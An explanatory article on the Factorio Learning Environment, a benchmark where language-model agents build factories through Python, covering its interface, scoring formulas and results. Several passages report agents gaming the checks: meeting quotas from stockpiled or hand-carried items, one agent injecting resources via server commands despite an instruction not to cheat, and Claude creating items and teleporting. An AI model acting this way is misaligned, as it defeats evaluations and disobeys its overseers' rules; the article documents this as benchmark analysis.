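# The Factorio Learning Environment: testing language-model agents by having them build factories

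## The game and the Python interface

The Factorio Learning Environment (FLE) is an open-source test of how well language models can plan, build and repair a growing system over many actions. The models play Factorio, a computer game about building factories, by writing short Python programs that act on a running copy of the game. In FLE, an agent is a language model together with its harness, which consists of the prompts, memory handling and retry rules that let the model act. Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan released FLE in March 2025.

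### Factorio

The Czech studio Wube Software released Factorio in 2020, after several years of early access. The player is an engineer stranded on an alien planet, shown from above as a grid of square tiles with deposits of iron, copper, coal, stone and oil. At first the player digs ore by hand and smelts it in a furnace. Soon the player can use mining drills to dig the ore and assembling machines to turn the smelted plates into parts. Conveyor belts carry items between machines, and small mechanical arms called inserters move items between belts and machines. Anything the player places on the map, such as a drill or a length of belt, is called an entity. Laboratories unlock better machines by consuming "science packs", which the factory must produce. The usual goal is to launch a rocket, but play can continue afterwards.

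Much of the game is working out production rates. An iron gear wheel takes two iron plates, and each plate takes one piece of ore. In an example on the 0.3.0 release page of the Factorio Learning Environment, an agent has to make 16 gear wheels a minute. It needs 32 plates a minute, and since an electric drill digs about 30 pieces of ore a minute, it needs two drills. Longer recipes require more machines and more materials per minute. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) reports that an electronic circuit, an early staple, takes more than ten machines handling about 15 items a minute, while a single rocket component takes more than 60 interlinked machines making over 1,000 items a minute.

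A machine in such a chain works only while its inputs arrive and its output has somewhere to go. If the inserter that should empty a furnace faces the wrong way, the furnace fills with plates and stops. Ore then backs up along the belt that feeds it until the drills stop too, while the assembling machines further on run out of plates. All of these machines are intact and correctly placed, but most now show a fault caused by the inserter, such as missing ingredients or no room for output.

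Research pushes the player towards ever larger factories. Hopkins and colleagues approximate its cost as

C[N] = 1000 × 2^(N−1)

where N is the research tier and C[N] the quantity of resources that a technology in that tier consumes. Tier 1 costs 1,000 units, tier 2 costs 2,000 and tier 10 costs 512,000. A factory that stays the same size therefore takes twice as long over each new tier. By the authors' count the rocket silo demands 300 times the resources of early automation research, a little over eight doublings. Some technologies have no final level, so the progression never runs out.

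### Who built FLE, and why

Writing as Jack (2025), Hopkins announced the project in *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, on 11 March 2025. He had begun it 18 months earlier, after years of playing the game, and the three authors had formed a team only a few months before the launch. Hopkins and Bakler were independent researchers, and Khan worked at the AI company Anthropic. Hopkins and colleagues later published the work in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

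The Factorio Learning Environment (FLE) argues that a benchmark with a finite list of problems can no longer tell models apart once several of them score near the maximum. A factory has no natural point of completion. Output runs from about 30 items a minute in the early game to millions a second in the largest factories, so the paper proposes comparing models by the order of magnitude of what they produce. Jack expected that the game would not be "solved" for at least six months, and possibly for years. Only open-play, the setting where the agent grows a factory on a generated map, has no maximum score. In lab-play, FLE's other setting, the agent must produce one item at a fixed rate, and a good enough agent could pass every task.

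A month before the launch, Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, had argued for using the same game for different reasons. Kant criticized static tests such as SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs a codebase until its unit tests pass. Nothing changes after the repair, so the score does not measure whether the agent could keep a system working as demands and circumstances change. Kant wanted an environment where researchers can change the objective or introduce disruptions partway through. FLE only partly provides this. Factorio's main disruption is its hostile wildlife, the "biters", which grow more aggressive as the factory pollutes. According to noddybear, in *Show HN*, the FLE team's announcement of version 0.3.0, the environment disables biters and leaves only cliffs as an obstacle. Most problems in an FLE factory therefore result from the agent's own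 actions.

### One cycle of interaction

FLE consists of a Python client, which contains an interpreter that runs the agent's programs, and an official Factorio server, which runs the game. According to Jack's post, the design came from discovering that the server's console accepts code in Lua, the game's scripting language, over a network connection. This lets outside software control the game without modifying it. The team then wrapped such Lua code in ordinary Python functions.

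In each cycle, the agent writes a program and the interpreter runs it. Whenever a line calls one of FLE's functions, the client sends a command to the server, a Lua script there performs the action in the game, and the result comes back as a Python object. An invalid action raises an error with an explanation. When the program ends, the agent reads the printed output and any error messages, then writes the next program.

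Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with a short iron-mining program. It calls `nearest` to find iron ore and `place_entity` to set a mining drill there, facing north, and stores the result as `drill`. It then uses `place_entity_next_to` to put an iron chest at `drill.drop_position`, where the drill releases its ore. Finally, it asserts that `drill.status` equals `EntityStatus.WORKING`, which raises an error if the drill is idle, and prints a list of all entities. The project's documentation, *Environment Overview*, shows the output as a drill with four pieces of coal as fuel, standing on a patch of 30,000 ore, and a chest that already holds 75 ore. This output is an illustration rather than a log, since the program never loads any coal.

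In the original version, the agent could see the map only through what its program printed. Without the print statement on the last line, it would have learned only that no error had occurred. It received no images. In the discussion under Jack's post, Bakler wrote that screenshots had not improved the performance of off-the-shelf models in a couple of tests, and that as the map filled up, the models grew more confused and invented directions and entities.

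### What the functions do, and what they leave to the agent

The paper counts 10 observation methods, which retrieve information, and 13 action methods, most of which change the game.

| Type | Purpose | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Find resources and free ground | `nearest`, `get_resource_patch`, `nearest_buildable`, `can_place_entity` |
| Observation | Inspect entities and their contents | `get_entity`, `get_entities`, `inspect_inventory` |
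| Observation | Look up requirements and progress | `get_prototype_recipe`, `get_connection_amount`, `get_research_progress` |
| Action | Build and rearrange | `place_entity`, `place_entity_next_to`, `connect_entities`, `rotate_entity`, `pickup_entity` |
| Action | Handle items | `harvest_resource`, `craft_item`, `insert_item`, `extract_item` |
| Action | Choose what to make or research | `set_entity_recipe`, `set_research` |
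| Action | Move and wait | `move_to`, `sleep` |

The agent's prompt gives the number as 27, and the full interface description has a few extras, such as a function for launching a rocket.

Variables persist from one program to the next, so an agent that stores a drill as `drill` can refer to it many programs later. It can also define functions and reuse them. However, the stored object is a snapshot of the drill at the moment of the call. If the drill later runs out of fuel, the object still shows it as working until the agent fetches it again with `get_entity`. The documentation's version of the mining example waits ten seconds before checking the drill's status, but it mistakenly checks the snapshot from when the drill was placed.

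The functions automate much of what a human player does by eye and with the mouse. According to the mid-2025 package page of the Factorio Learning Environment, `nearest` searches within 500 tiles, `move_to` finds a way around obstacles, and `craft_item` also makes any intermediate parts a recipe needs. The most powerful function, `connect_entities`, works out a route between two machines and lays the belts, pipes or power poles.

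No function designs the factory, so the agent decides how many machines to build, where to put them, how much room to leave for inserters and belts, and which way everything faces. `nearest_buildable` finds a free area, but the agent must specify its size. Direction is easy to get wrong. In the gear-wheel example from the Factorio Learning Environment, the agent places an inserter to the right of an assembling machine and must then turn it to the left so that it feeds the machine. In the launch discussion, the team said that single-tile errors were a typical failure and that the models found it hard to recover from them.

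At launch, the interface also left out trains, logistics robots and programmable circuits. Hopkins and colleagues checked that an agent could progress from each step toward a rocket to the next, and they themselves outperformed the agents in the same amount of game time. They did not know whether a person could finish the game in a reasonable time using only the Python functions.

### The original harness

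In the March 2025 experiments, the model's input for each new program was a description of the interface, a manual of common patterns with code examples, and a memory of earlier programs with their output. The model was instructed to plan in words first, considering whether the last program had failed and what next step would be most useful, and then to write the code.

A long run produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness kept the most recent 32 steps in full and condensed everything older into a report of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It also removed old lists of entities because, according to the package page of the Factorio Learning Environment, they filled up the model's input and confused it. As a result, an agent can lose track of its own early work. If it placed a furnace a few hundred steps ago and the position is neither in the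 report nor saved in a variable, the agent has to query the map again.

### What counts as a step

Hopkins and colleagues measure the length of a run in steps, a word they use in two senses. They define a step as a single submission to the Factorio server, and their plot of open-play scores equates steps with server calls. A program can make many such calls; the small mining example makes four. But when they describe the 32-step memory, or report the share of steps that ended in an execution error, they evidently use "step" to mean a whole program.

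Open-play runs contain far fewer programs than steps. Each model had eight runs of 5,000 steps, so at one program per step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, would have written 40,000 programs. The paper's appendix lists 3,297, or about 412 per run, which is one program for every 12 steps. The token counts fit the smaller number. Claude's open-play output was 3.25 million tokens, or about 985 for each of the 3,297 programs, which is a plausible length for code that averaged 65 lines per program. With 40,000 programs, the average would be 81 tokens, too few for 65 lines.

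This is strong evidence but not proof, because the paper does not state that either figure covers all eight runs, and the table of programs is labelled open-play in its caption but lab-play in the sentence above it. The code released later also counts steps differently. On the mid-2025 package page, a step is one round of observing, planning and running a program, and an open-play run has 5,000 steps. In the March 2025 results, 5,000 steps probably represent several hundred decisions by the model, so it would be a mistake to cite them as thousands of decisions.

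### Version 0.3.0

The FLE team released version 0.3.0 in the autumn of 2025. It made the software follow Gym, OpenAI's convention for connecting learning programs to environments, which earlier packages had followed only partially. The researcher's code calls `reset` to start a task and `step` to submit an action, and `step` returns an observation and a reward. In FLE's Gym interface, an action contains one program, so each step submits one program.

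Besides printed output and errors, the observation now contains every entity on the map, the agent's inventory, the state of research and the factory's production rates. The new harness turns these fields into text for the model, so an agent no longer depends on its own print statements to know what it has built.

Version 0.3.0 also ended FLE's dependence on the game client, the program a human player runs. The original server could run headless (without a display), but someone had to connect a licensed copy of the game to activate it. Dropping that requirement makes it practical to run many games in parallel. The release also added a headless renderer that produces realistic images of the factory. *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) describes the previous release, which could draw only simplified maps. In version 0.4.3, users need their own copy of Factorio only for optional rendering.

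The harness also now replaces the fixed 32-step window with one continuous conversation, and has the model summarise the older part when the token limit approaches. Differences between the March 2025 and version 0.3.0 scores therefore reflect changes in what the agent could see and remember, as well as in the model being tested.

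## Lab-play: producing one item at a set rate

In lab-play, an agent has to build a factory that produces one named item at a required rate. The agent starts on a prepared map with resources nearby, a fixed stock of machines in its inventory and all research unlocked. This lets it design a production line, build it and get it running without first having to explore or mine ore by hand to make its first machines.

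### Targets and quotas

The March 2025 version has 24 target items. The easiest, iron ore, takes at most two machines, and the hardest, the utility science pack used in late-game research, takes close to 100. The project's documentation page *Gym Environment Registry* sorts the items into six groups.

| Group | Target items |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | iron ore, iron plate, steel plate, plastic bar |
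| Components | iron gear wheel, inserter, engine unit, battery, low density structure |
| Circuits | electronic circuit, advanced circuit, processing unit |
| Science packs | automation, logistic, military, chemical, production, utility |
| Oil and chemicals | crude oil, petroleum gas, sulfuric acid, sulfur |
| Military | stone wall, piercing rounds magazine |

The starting stock is the same for every target and includes 50 electric mining drills, 500 pieces of belt, 50 electric inserters, ten assembling machines, ten electric furnaces, five oil refineries and five chemical plants. Hopkins and colleagues consider this stock sufficient for all 24 tasks and established that every task is possible.

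To complete a task, the factory must make 16 of a solid item, or 250 units of a fluid, in 60 seconds of game time. The authors started from the figure of 16 and converted it to fluids through the game's item prices. A piece of iron ore has a price of 3.1 and a unit of crude oil a price of 0.2, so the amount of oil worth as much as 16 pieces of ore is

16 × 3.1 / 0.2 = 248

which they rounded to 250. They used the same 250 for petroleum gas and sulfuric acid, and the same 16 for every solid item from ore to science packs. A single electric drill digs nearly twice the iron-ore quota. The required rate therefore stays low throughout, and the tasks become harder because the recipes become longer.

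After each step, the agent must leave the factory alone for a 60-second holdout period while the environment measures its throughput. The agent completes the task if throughput reaches the target rate in any one of these periods, so the factory does not have to keep working afterwards.

In the March 2025 experiments, a run ended after 128 API calls, which probably allowed far fewer than 128 programs. If the paper's cost table covers all the lab-play runs, the models wrote about 7,100 tokens per run, enough for roughly ten programs of the length they wrote in open-play.

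The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues has 33 lab-play tasks across three settings, all with fixed resources. The documentation still lists the original 24, and the scores below come from those 24.

### Building a gear-wheel factory

Even a short recipe requires a good deal of construction. On the 0.3.0 release page, Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make 16 iron gear wheels a minute. To generate electricity, it first places a pump at the water's edge, then a boiler and a steam engine, joins them with pipes and loads 20 pieces of coal. Five seconds later it checks that the engine is producing power.

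The agent then places the two drills it calculated it would need, with an electric furnace directly below each. One assembling machine can make 90 gear wheels a minute, far more than the task requires. The agent puts it at least 20 tiles from the furnaces, with one inserter to load plates and another to unload gear wheels.

At this stage each part of the factory works, but nothing carries plates from the furnaces to the assembling machine. The agent's first attempt to lay a belt fails because the two wooden chests where plates have been piling up stand where the belts need to begin. It takes 351 plates out of each chest, picks up the chests and tries again. This attempt fails too, because a third chest, meant as a buffer for the assembling machine, blocks the other end of the route. The agent removes it, connects the belts and refuels the boiler, and the factory reaches the quota.

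The agent got the arithmetic right the first time, but three chests it had placed delayed it because each stood where a belt later had to run.

### Mean success rates, March and May 2025

Hopkins and colleagues originally tested six models, with four runs per task, and reported the average share of runs that succeeded. The team added three results in the environment's May 2025 release notes. One came from a harness with backtracking, which restores the game to its earlier state whenever a program fails.

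| Model | Published | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with backtracking | May 2025 | 28.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | March 2025 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | March 2025 | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | March 2025 | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | March 2025 | 5.2% |

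Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.9% corresponds to 21 successes in 96 runs. The paper also reports that it completed 7 of the 24 tasks. If that means it solved each of the seven at least once, all 21 successes came from the 28 runs on those tasks. Claude was therefore fairly reliable on a few simple items, succeeding in 75% of runs, and failed every run on the other 17 tasks. This split isn't visible in the average, because an agent with a one-in-five chance on every task would have scored about the same.

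Some differences in the table are too small to rank models by. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 are 1.5 points apart, with reported standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.7 points. The two weakest models, Llama and GPT-4o mini, score 5.2% and 4.2% in the team's May table, both lower than in the March paper. GPT-4o mini scored 5.2% in March, so a copying error is a plausible cause.

The gains between March and May came from a newer model and from backtracking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.2 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while backtracking alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 6.2 points. With backtracking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also built working factories for electronic circuits and automation science packs, neither of which it had managed before.

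### Why success falls as recipes lengthen

In the March 2025 results, models succeeded less often as the target item's recipe became more complex. The better models could build a factory of about three sections, each a group of machines that does one job, such as smelting iron. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini succeeded only when one section was enough. Claude's best factories joined more than ten machines, and one turned coal and crude oil into 40 plastic bars a minute, two and a half times the quota. But according to Hopkins and colleagues, even the strongest models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when the item had over three ingredients.

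An automation science pack takes one gear wheel and one copper plate, so making 16 packs a minute requires only 16 more pieces of ore than making 16 gear wheels. However, the factory also needs a copper mine with its own smelting, and an assembly section that receives two different ingredients. Agents usually managed to produce electricity and metal plates, but failed to add the assembly sections.

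One reason for the decline is that a factory produces nothing unless every section works. Suppose an agent builds each section correctly 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will complete a one-section factory 80% of the time but a five-section factory only 33% of the time. In practice, work on a new section could damage an old one, so the mistakes were not independent. On the harder tasks, the share of the target's chain of ingredients that a factory was producing rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell as agents broke parts that had been working.

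"Factorio Learning Environment" reports three frequent layout errors, which an agent discovers at different times. If the agent tries to put one machine on top of another, the placement fails and the program stops with an error. If it puts them too close together, both machines run normally, and the problem appears only when the agent finds no room for a belt or an inserter between them. A misplaced inserter may leave machines idle elsewhere in the factory without causing an error. The last two mistakes become more common in larger factories, which have more connections.

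Hopkins and colleagues attribute these errors to weak spatial reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the agents had to reconstruct a two-dimensional layout from printed coordinates. However, the team found informally that the map images in the May 2025 release did not improve scores much. This is some evidence that the text format was not the only cause, though it does not come from a controlled comparison.

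### The September 2025 results and pass@8

For the 0.3.0 release, Hopkins and colleagues tested the strongest models of September 2025 in runs of 64 steps. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the four leading proprietary models, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For the first time, models solved some tasks in the harder half, where recipes can involve more than a dozen ingredients. Recordings on the release page show Claude making batteries, which require metal and an oil-based chemical chain. Open-source models matched the best results from May and succeeded at making electronic circuits, steel, sulfur and plastic.

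The team regards this as a substantial improvement on the previous release. It is hard to say how large the improvement was, because the measure had changed. The new results are a grid of tasks and models that shows pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)^8

| Success rate per run | pass@8 |
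|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.6% |

A model that solves a task in one run out of five has a pass@8 of about 83% on that task. Comparing that figure with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 29.1% would suggest a large improvement that might not exist.

An average pass@8 also cannot be converted into a mean success rate, because it depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves 6 of the 24 tasks and never solves the others has a mean success rate of 25%, as does an agent that solves each task a quarter of the time. But the first has an average pass@8 of 25%, and the second has 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to the first kind in March 2025. It solved 7 tasks at least once in four runs each, for a pass@4 of 29.2% and a mean success rate of 21.9%. That pass@4 happens to be almost exactly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mean success rate, so comparing the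 two figures would hide the improvement between the models.

The successes on harder tasks are better evidence of progress than the overall level, since earlier models had not solved those tasks at all. However, the newer models had eight runs instead of four, and a model with a 5% success rate on a task has about a 19% chance of solving it at least once in four runs and a 34% chance in eight. The agents also had the new harness of version 0.3.0, which gave them fuller observations. The models had probably improved, but these results do not show how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness and the extra runs.

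The authors note that the order of the four models, and the gaps between them, resembled those on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, more than those on exam-style benchmarks. A comparison of only four models is weak evidence that lab-play predicts performance at real work.

The submission instructions for the Factorio Learning Environment's public leaderboard call for yet another measure, the number of lab tasks completed. The submission form has no field for the number of runs, so a team that made 20 attempts at each task would have an advantage over one that made four.

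The September 2025 results appear to be the latest published lab-play scores. Researchers have since used FLE with newer models, but for other purposes. *Prime Agent* (2026), for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 researched 24 of 196 technologies in a seven-day run. The lab-play scores therefore describe the models of 2025 and don't show what current ones could do.

### Quotas met from stored items

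An agent can complete a task without building an automatic factory. Hopkins and colleagues report that many of the successful agents in September 2025 used partly manual methods on the more complex tasks. They carried materials between machines themselves, or filled chests with intermediate products for the machines to use during the check. This weakens the evidence from the harder half of the tasks, because some of those successes may have avoided the long chains of connections that make the items hard to produce.

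The holdout period only prevents an agent from loading a machine or crafting items by hand while the environment is measuring production. The agent can still do both beforehand. In the gear-wheel example, a minute's quota uses up 32 plates, and the agent had 702 in its two chests. If it had moved them all to the chest that fed the assembling machine, it could have met the quota for almost 22 minutes without laying a belt. The release page describes the test as coming after the 60 seconds, and the March paper describes it as taking place during them, but the stock would have been more than enough in either case.

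The authors propose to fix this by raising the quotas. Higher output uses up stored materials faster, so the agent would have to make more trips between checks. At a high enough quota, carrying everything by hand would take more actions than the agent has. The authors label the September tests "Throughput Level 1", which suggests they plan higher levels.

However, higher quotas also require larger factories, so if an agent failed, it would be unclear whether it could not automate the process or could not build on that scale. A longer holdout period would avoid this problem. At 16 gear wheels a minute, a one-hour check would use 1,920 plates, so a stock of 702 would run out long before the end. The two drills and one assembling machine in the example could keep running as long as they had power. A longer check would take more simulation time, especially if the environment ran it after every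 step.

Neither change would stop an agent that creates materials from nothing. In another experiment reported in *Prime Agent*, an agent found that commands sent to the game server could put resources directly into assembling machines. It used this trick despite a recurring instruction not to cheat, and saved it as a skill. To catch this, a test would have to trace the materials back to the mines as well as count the finished items.

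In 2026, an agent still carried items by hand in a much larger task. *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) describes a run with different software in which the model launched a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time. Late in the game, it failed to connect some of its production systems, so it repeatedly ferried supplies between parts of the factory. A rocket needs vastly more material than any lab-play check, but the model had no time limit for delivering it. Requiring a large total therefore did not force full automation. To do that, a test must require a rate that the factory sustains after the agent stops helping.

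## Open-play: growing a factory without an end point

In open-play, the agent starts on a generated map with the instruction to "build the largest factory possible". It has no quota and decides for itself what to build next. It starts without the large stock of machines and unlocked research that lab-play provides. The map covers four trillion tiles, so space never runs out.

For the March 2025 results, Hopkins and colleagues gave each model eight runs of 5,000 steps, which probably means several hundred programs per run. They report the median run so that one lucky or broken run doesn't determine a model's result. They measure an agent's progress by its production score, which is the value of what it made, and by the number of milestones it reached.

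### Prices and the production score

To compare an agent that smelts iron with one that makes plastic, Hopkins and colleagues use Factorio's own price system. It starts with fixed prices for raw materials: 3.1 for iron ore, 3.6 for copper ore, 3.0 for coal, 2.4 for stone and 8.2 for uranium ore. The price V(i) of any other item i follows from its recipe:

V(i) = min over r in R_i of [ α(n_r) × C_r + ln(e_r + 1) × √C_r ]

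with

C_r = Σ_j c_{j,r} × V(j)  and  α(n) = 1.025^(n−2)

R_i is the set of recipes that make item i, and the minimum selects the one that gives the lowest price. Recipe r needs an amount c_{j,r} of ingredient j, so C_r is the total price of its ingredients. The number of different ingredients is n_r. The multiplier α raises C_r by about 2.5% for each ingredient beyond two, and lowers it by about 2.4% if there is only one. The paper calls e_r the energy that the recipe requires, which in Factorio's data is the crafting time in seconds. Slower recipes therefore give items higher prices, though the part of the price that depends on e_r grows only with the square root of C_r.

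A furnace turns one piece of iron ore into a plate in 3.2 seconds, so

V(plate) = 3.1 / 1.025 + ln(4.2) × √3.1 = 3.02 + 2.53 = 5.55

A gear wheel takes two plates, worth 11.10 together, and half a second:

V(gear) = 11.10 / 1.025 + ln(1.5) × √11.10 = 10.83 + 1.35 = 12.18

The production score at time t adds up these prices over all items and fluids:

PS(t) = Σ_i V(i) × (P_i(t) − C_i(t))

P_i(t) is the amount of item i that the agent and its factory have produced since the start, and C_i(t) (unrelated to C_r in the price formula) is the amount they have consumed. Subtracting consumption prevents the same material from being counted several times as it moves through the factory.

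| Event | Value produced | Value consumed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drill digs two pieces of ore | 6.20 | 0 | 6.20 |
| A furnace smelts them into two plates | 11.10 | 6.20 | 11.10 |
| An assembling machine makes one gear wheel | 12.18 | 11.10 | 12.18 |

The plates no longer count separately once they are made into the gear wheel. Without the subtraction, the score for this one gear wheel would have been 29.48 points.

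Hopkins and colleagues expect the prices to encourage sophisticated factories, because items with longer production chains are worth more. This incentive is weak early in the game. Making the gear wheel adds only 1.08 points, less than half of what smelting one plate adds, and an agent that stopped at plates would have 91% of the gear wheel's value. More elaborate processing can add more. Every minute, the plastic factory that Claude 3.5 Sonnet built in lab-play turned raw materials worth 224 points into plastic worth 352, a gain of 57%.

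The score is also a running total, and open-play limits the number of steps rather than the game time. One call to `sleep` can let up to 15 seconds pass. In that time, ten electric drills with enough furnaces would produce 75 iron plates, worth about 416 points. Claude averaged about 59 points per step over its open-play runs. An agent with a modest working mine could gain a lot by waiting while its fuel, ore and storage space lasted. It therefore helps that the paper plots elapsed game time alongside the final scores.

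### Milestones and hand-made items

An agent reaches a milestone when it first produces a type of item or completes a new technology. Making more gear wheels after the first adds no milestones, so they measure the variety of what an agent has made, while the production score also depends on the quantity.

Hand-made items almost certainly count towards both the production score and the milestones. Hopkins and colleagues don't say outright that the output of `craft_item` counts, but they define the production score as covering all items produced, and they take their figures from the game's production statistics, which include what a player crafts by hand. Llama 3.3 70B also reached 26 milestones without developing a production line of more than three entities, which it could hardly have done if only automated production counted.

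Early milestones are easy to reach. An electric inserter requires a gear wheel and an electronic circuit, and the circuit requires copper cable. Since `craft_item` also makes the intermediate parts, an agent with enough metal plates could make all four items for the first time in a single call, without automating any of them.

### Results of the March 2025 runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest results on both measures.

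| Model | Median production score | Milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293,206 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54,998 | 26 |

Claude scored more than five times as high as Llama but reached only two more milestones. It made almost the same number of different items as Llama, but in far larger quantities. Claude's score is worth about 53,000 iron plates, and Llama's about 9,900. Ten electric drills and their furnaces could produce 53,000 plates in three hours.

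The models differ little in milestones because both could reach most of the early ones by hand. Later items require either more materials than an agent can practically gather without automation, or technologies that can only be unlocked with a supply of science packs. The weaker models looked promising early on but struggled once progress required automation and a way to move goods around. At that point an agent may go a long time without reaching a new milestone, though its score keeps rising if it has a working factory.

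Most of Claude's fivefold lead probably came from mining and smelting on a larger scale, since simple assembly adds little to an item's price. Claude did build and power a laboratory and set aside part of its production for science packs, but Hopkins and colleagues report that agents in open-play failed to automate even electronic circuits. The lead therefore doesn't mean that Claude's factories were five times as complex. It is also smaller than one order of magnitude, the unit that Hopkins and colleagues propose for comparing agents.

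### The return on research

Research lowers the score before it can raise it. A copper plate is worth 6.24 under the price formula, and an automation science pack, which takes one gear wheel, one copper plate and five seconds to make, is worth 26.1. Laboratories use up packs without producing any item, so a technology that requires 100 packs lowers the score by about 2,600. The agent gains overall only if the technology later increases the value of its output by more than that.

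An agent that chose each action by its immediate effect on the score would never do research. This problem is common in strategy games. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of positions from eight strategy games and found that the position with the higher score led to the worse outcome in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game. In open-play, the final score is itself the outcome, but scores read partway through a run can mislead in the same way. An agent that has just used resources for research may look worse than one that has neglected it.

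Hopkins and colleagues conclude that agents that invest in technology score much higher. Their evidence comes mainly from Claude, the only model they found to invest consistently, although they write in the paper's introduction that GPT-4o also invested heavily. Around step 3,000, Claude began using electric mining drills. Its iron plate production rose, and its score grew from about 200,000 to 300,000 by the end.

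The totals alone don't show that Claude's growth accelerated. Claude earned its first 200,000 points at an average of 67 per step. At that rate it would have reached 333,000 by step 5,000, more than its actual score of 293,206. The drills may still have ended a slow period, and the rise in plate production suggests that they helped.

The drills also probably didn't result from research. FLE ran on version 1.1 of Factorio, where players can craft electric drills from the beginning, and the paper's list of technologies available to agents doesn't include them. Claude instead needed a power supply and enough parts, including circuits, which it presumably crafted by hand. The episode is better evidence for investing in equipment than in research.

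How much an agent should invest also depends on the time it has left. A technology finished 50 steps before the end of a run will rarely add enough production to make up for the science packs it used. Stronger models from 2026 seem to take account of this. In *FM-Bench* (2026), where 15 models manage competing teams over 20 simulated years, the higher-scoring models cut back on investments that were slow to produce returns as the end approached. Most of the models in the March 2025 experiments invested too little in research, even with thousands of steps left.

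### Choosing what to build

Open-play has no production quota like those in lab-play, so the agent has to turn a vague instruction into a series of useful projects. Hopkins and colleagues found that the models often chose short-sighted ones. Gemini 2 Flash spent 100 steps crafting more than 300 wooden chests by hand. The paper doesn't give a value for wood, but if wood were worth as much as iron ore, 300 chests would be worth about 2,100 points, or less than 1% of Claude's score. An agent needs some chests for storage, but making 300 doesn't increase production. Other agents built small, separate factories instead of expanding one that already worked.

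In lab-play, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini did almost as well as GPT-4o and automated the production of simple items, but in open-play they rarely tried to build factories and produced few items with several ingredients. Hopkins and colleagues infer that these models were worse at setting objectives than at carrying them out.

That explanation is plausible, but open-play differs from lab-play in more than the missing quota. The agent must also find ore, gather materials and make most of its machines before it can build much. A model that was bad at this might never have enough parts for a factory, even if its plans were sensible. To test which explanation is right, researchers could put agents on the same generated maps and tell them to produce, say, 16 iron plates a minute. If DeepSeek and Gemini then built factories, the difficulty in open-play would be choosing a goal. The paper reports no such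 experiment.

The instruction may have added to the confusion. An agent could reasonably take "largest" to mean the most machines or the most land, but the production score measures the value of output. A large factory full of idle machines would follow the instruction and still score lower than a small one that ran continuously.

### What the experiments cost

Hopkins and colleagues put the total cost of their March 2025 experiments at $1,318.28, including lab-play.

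| Experiment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open-play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $502.62 |
| Open-play, GPT-4o | $402.06 |
| Open-play, Llama 3.3 70B | $75.78 |
| Open-play, GPT-4o mini | $19.20 |
| Lab-play, all models | $318.62 |

The breakdown has no open-play entry for DeepSeek-v3 or Gemini, so the true total may be higher. If Claude's entry covers all eight of its runs, each run cost about $63.

Most of this money paid for the models' input. Claude processed 151 million input tokens and generated 3.2 million output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, input accounted for about $454 of the $503. The harness sent the model about 46,000 tokens before each new program. This amount stayed roughly constant because the harness condensed older work, so a run twice as long would have cost about twice as much.

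### Full-game runs in 2026

In the spring of 2026, hobbyists who connected Claude to Factorio with their own software still ran into many of the problems of the 2025 experiments. *claude plays factorio* (2026), a blog post from April, describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, direct access to the game's scripting interface. With no guidance about the rules, it teleported instead of walking, and when mining didn't work as it expected, it created the items in its inventory. The blogger then wrote tools meant to make it follow the rules.

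In the follow-up post *claude plays factorio 2* (2026), Claude got a few automation science packs onto a belt. But it had put iron and copper plates into the same chest, and the iron came out first and was made into gear wheels. A few days later, according to *Claude Plays Factorio* (2026), the blogger spent about an hour getting Claude to place a standard pair of coal drills. *Factorio MCP Server* (2026), a thread on the game's forum, describes a run that got as far as setting up assembling machines for the first two kinds of science pack. Claude supplied the machines from chests it had filled with hand-crafted parts.

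By August, *Prime Agent* could divide the work in Factorio among four characters under the control of parallel subagents.

The run that Madden reported on 31 October 2026 got much further and launched a rocket. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at a low thinking setting. It played through a small Python library that imposed the restrictions a human player faces. The character could only act on things within its reach, and the model could not see parts of the map hidden by the fog of war. FLE agents can find resources more easily because they can call `nearest`. As in FLE, there were no enemies.

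Madden had planned to stop the run after chemical science, the stage when a factory needs oil products, and expected the model to have trouble expanding its factory there. The model did well enough that Madden let it continue. Its progress slowed later, when it had to carry supplies between production systems it had failed to connect. The launch came after 13.5 hours of game time.

Even so, this was a large advance on Madden's previous attempts with GPT-5.5, which had failed to use conveyor belts at all. Part of the improvement may have come from the software, whose library had changed from Bash, a command-line language, to Python. Madden had used the earlier Bash version with Claude Code.

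A rocket requires thousands of electronic circuits, as well as fuel and light structural parts made with oil products. Madden's run therefore supersedes the March 2025 finding that agents cannot reach complex production. The launch came almost 20 months after FLE's release, which fits Jack's forecast that nobody would solve the game within six months.

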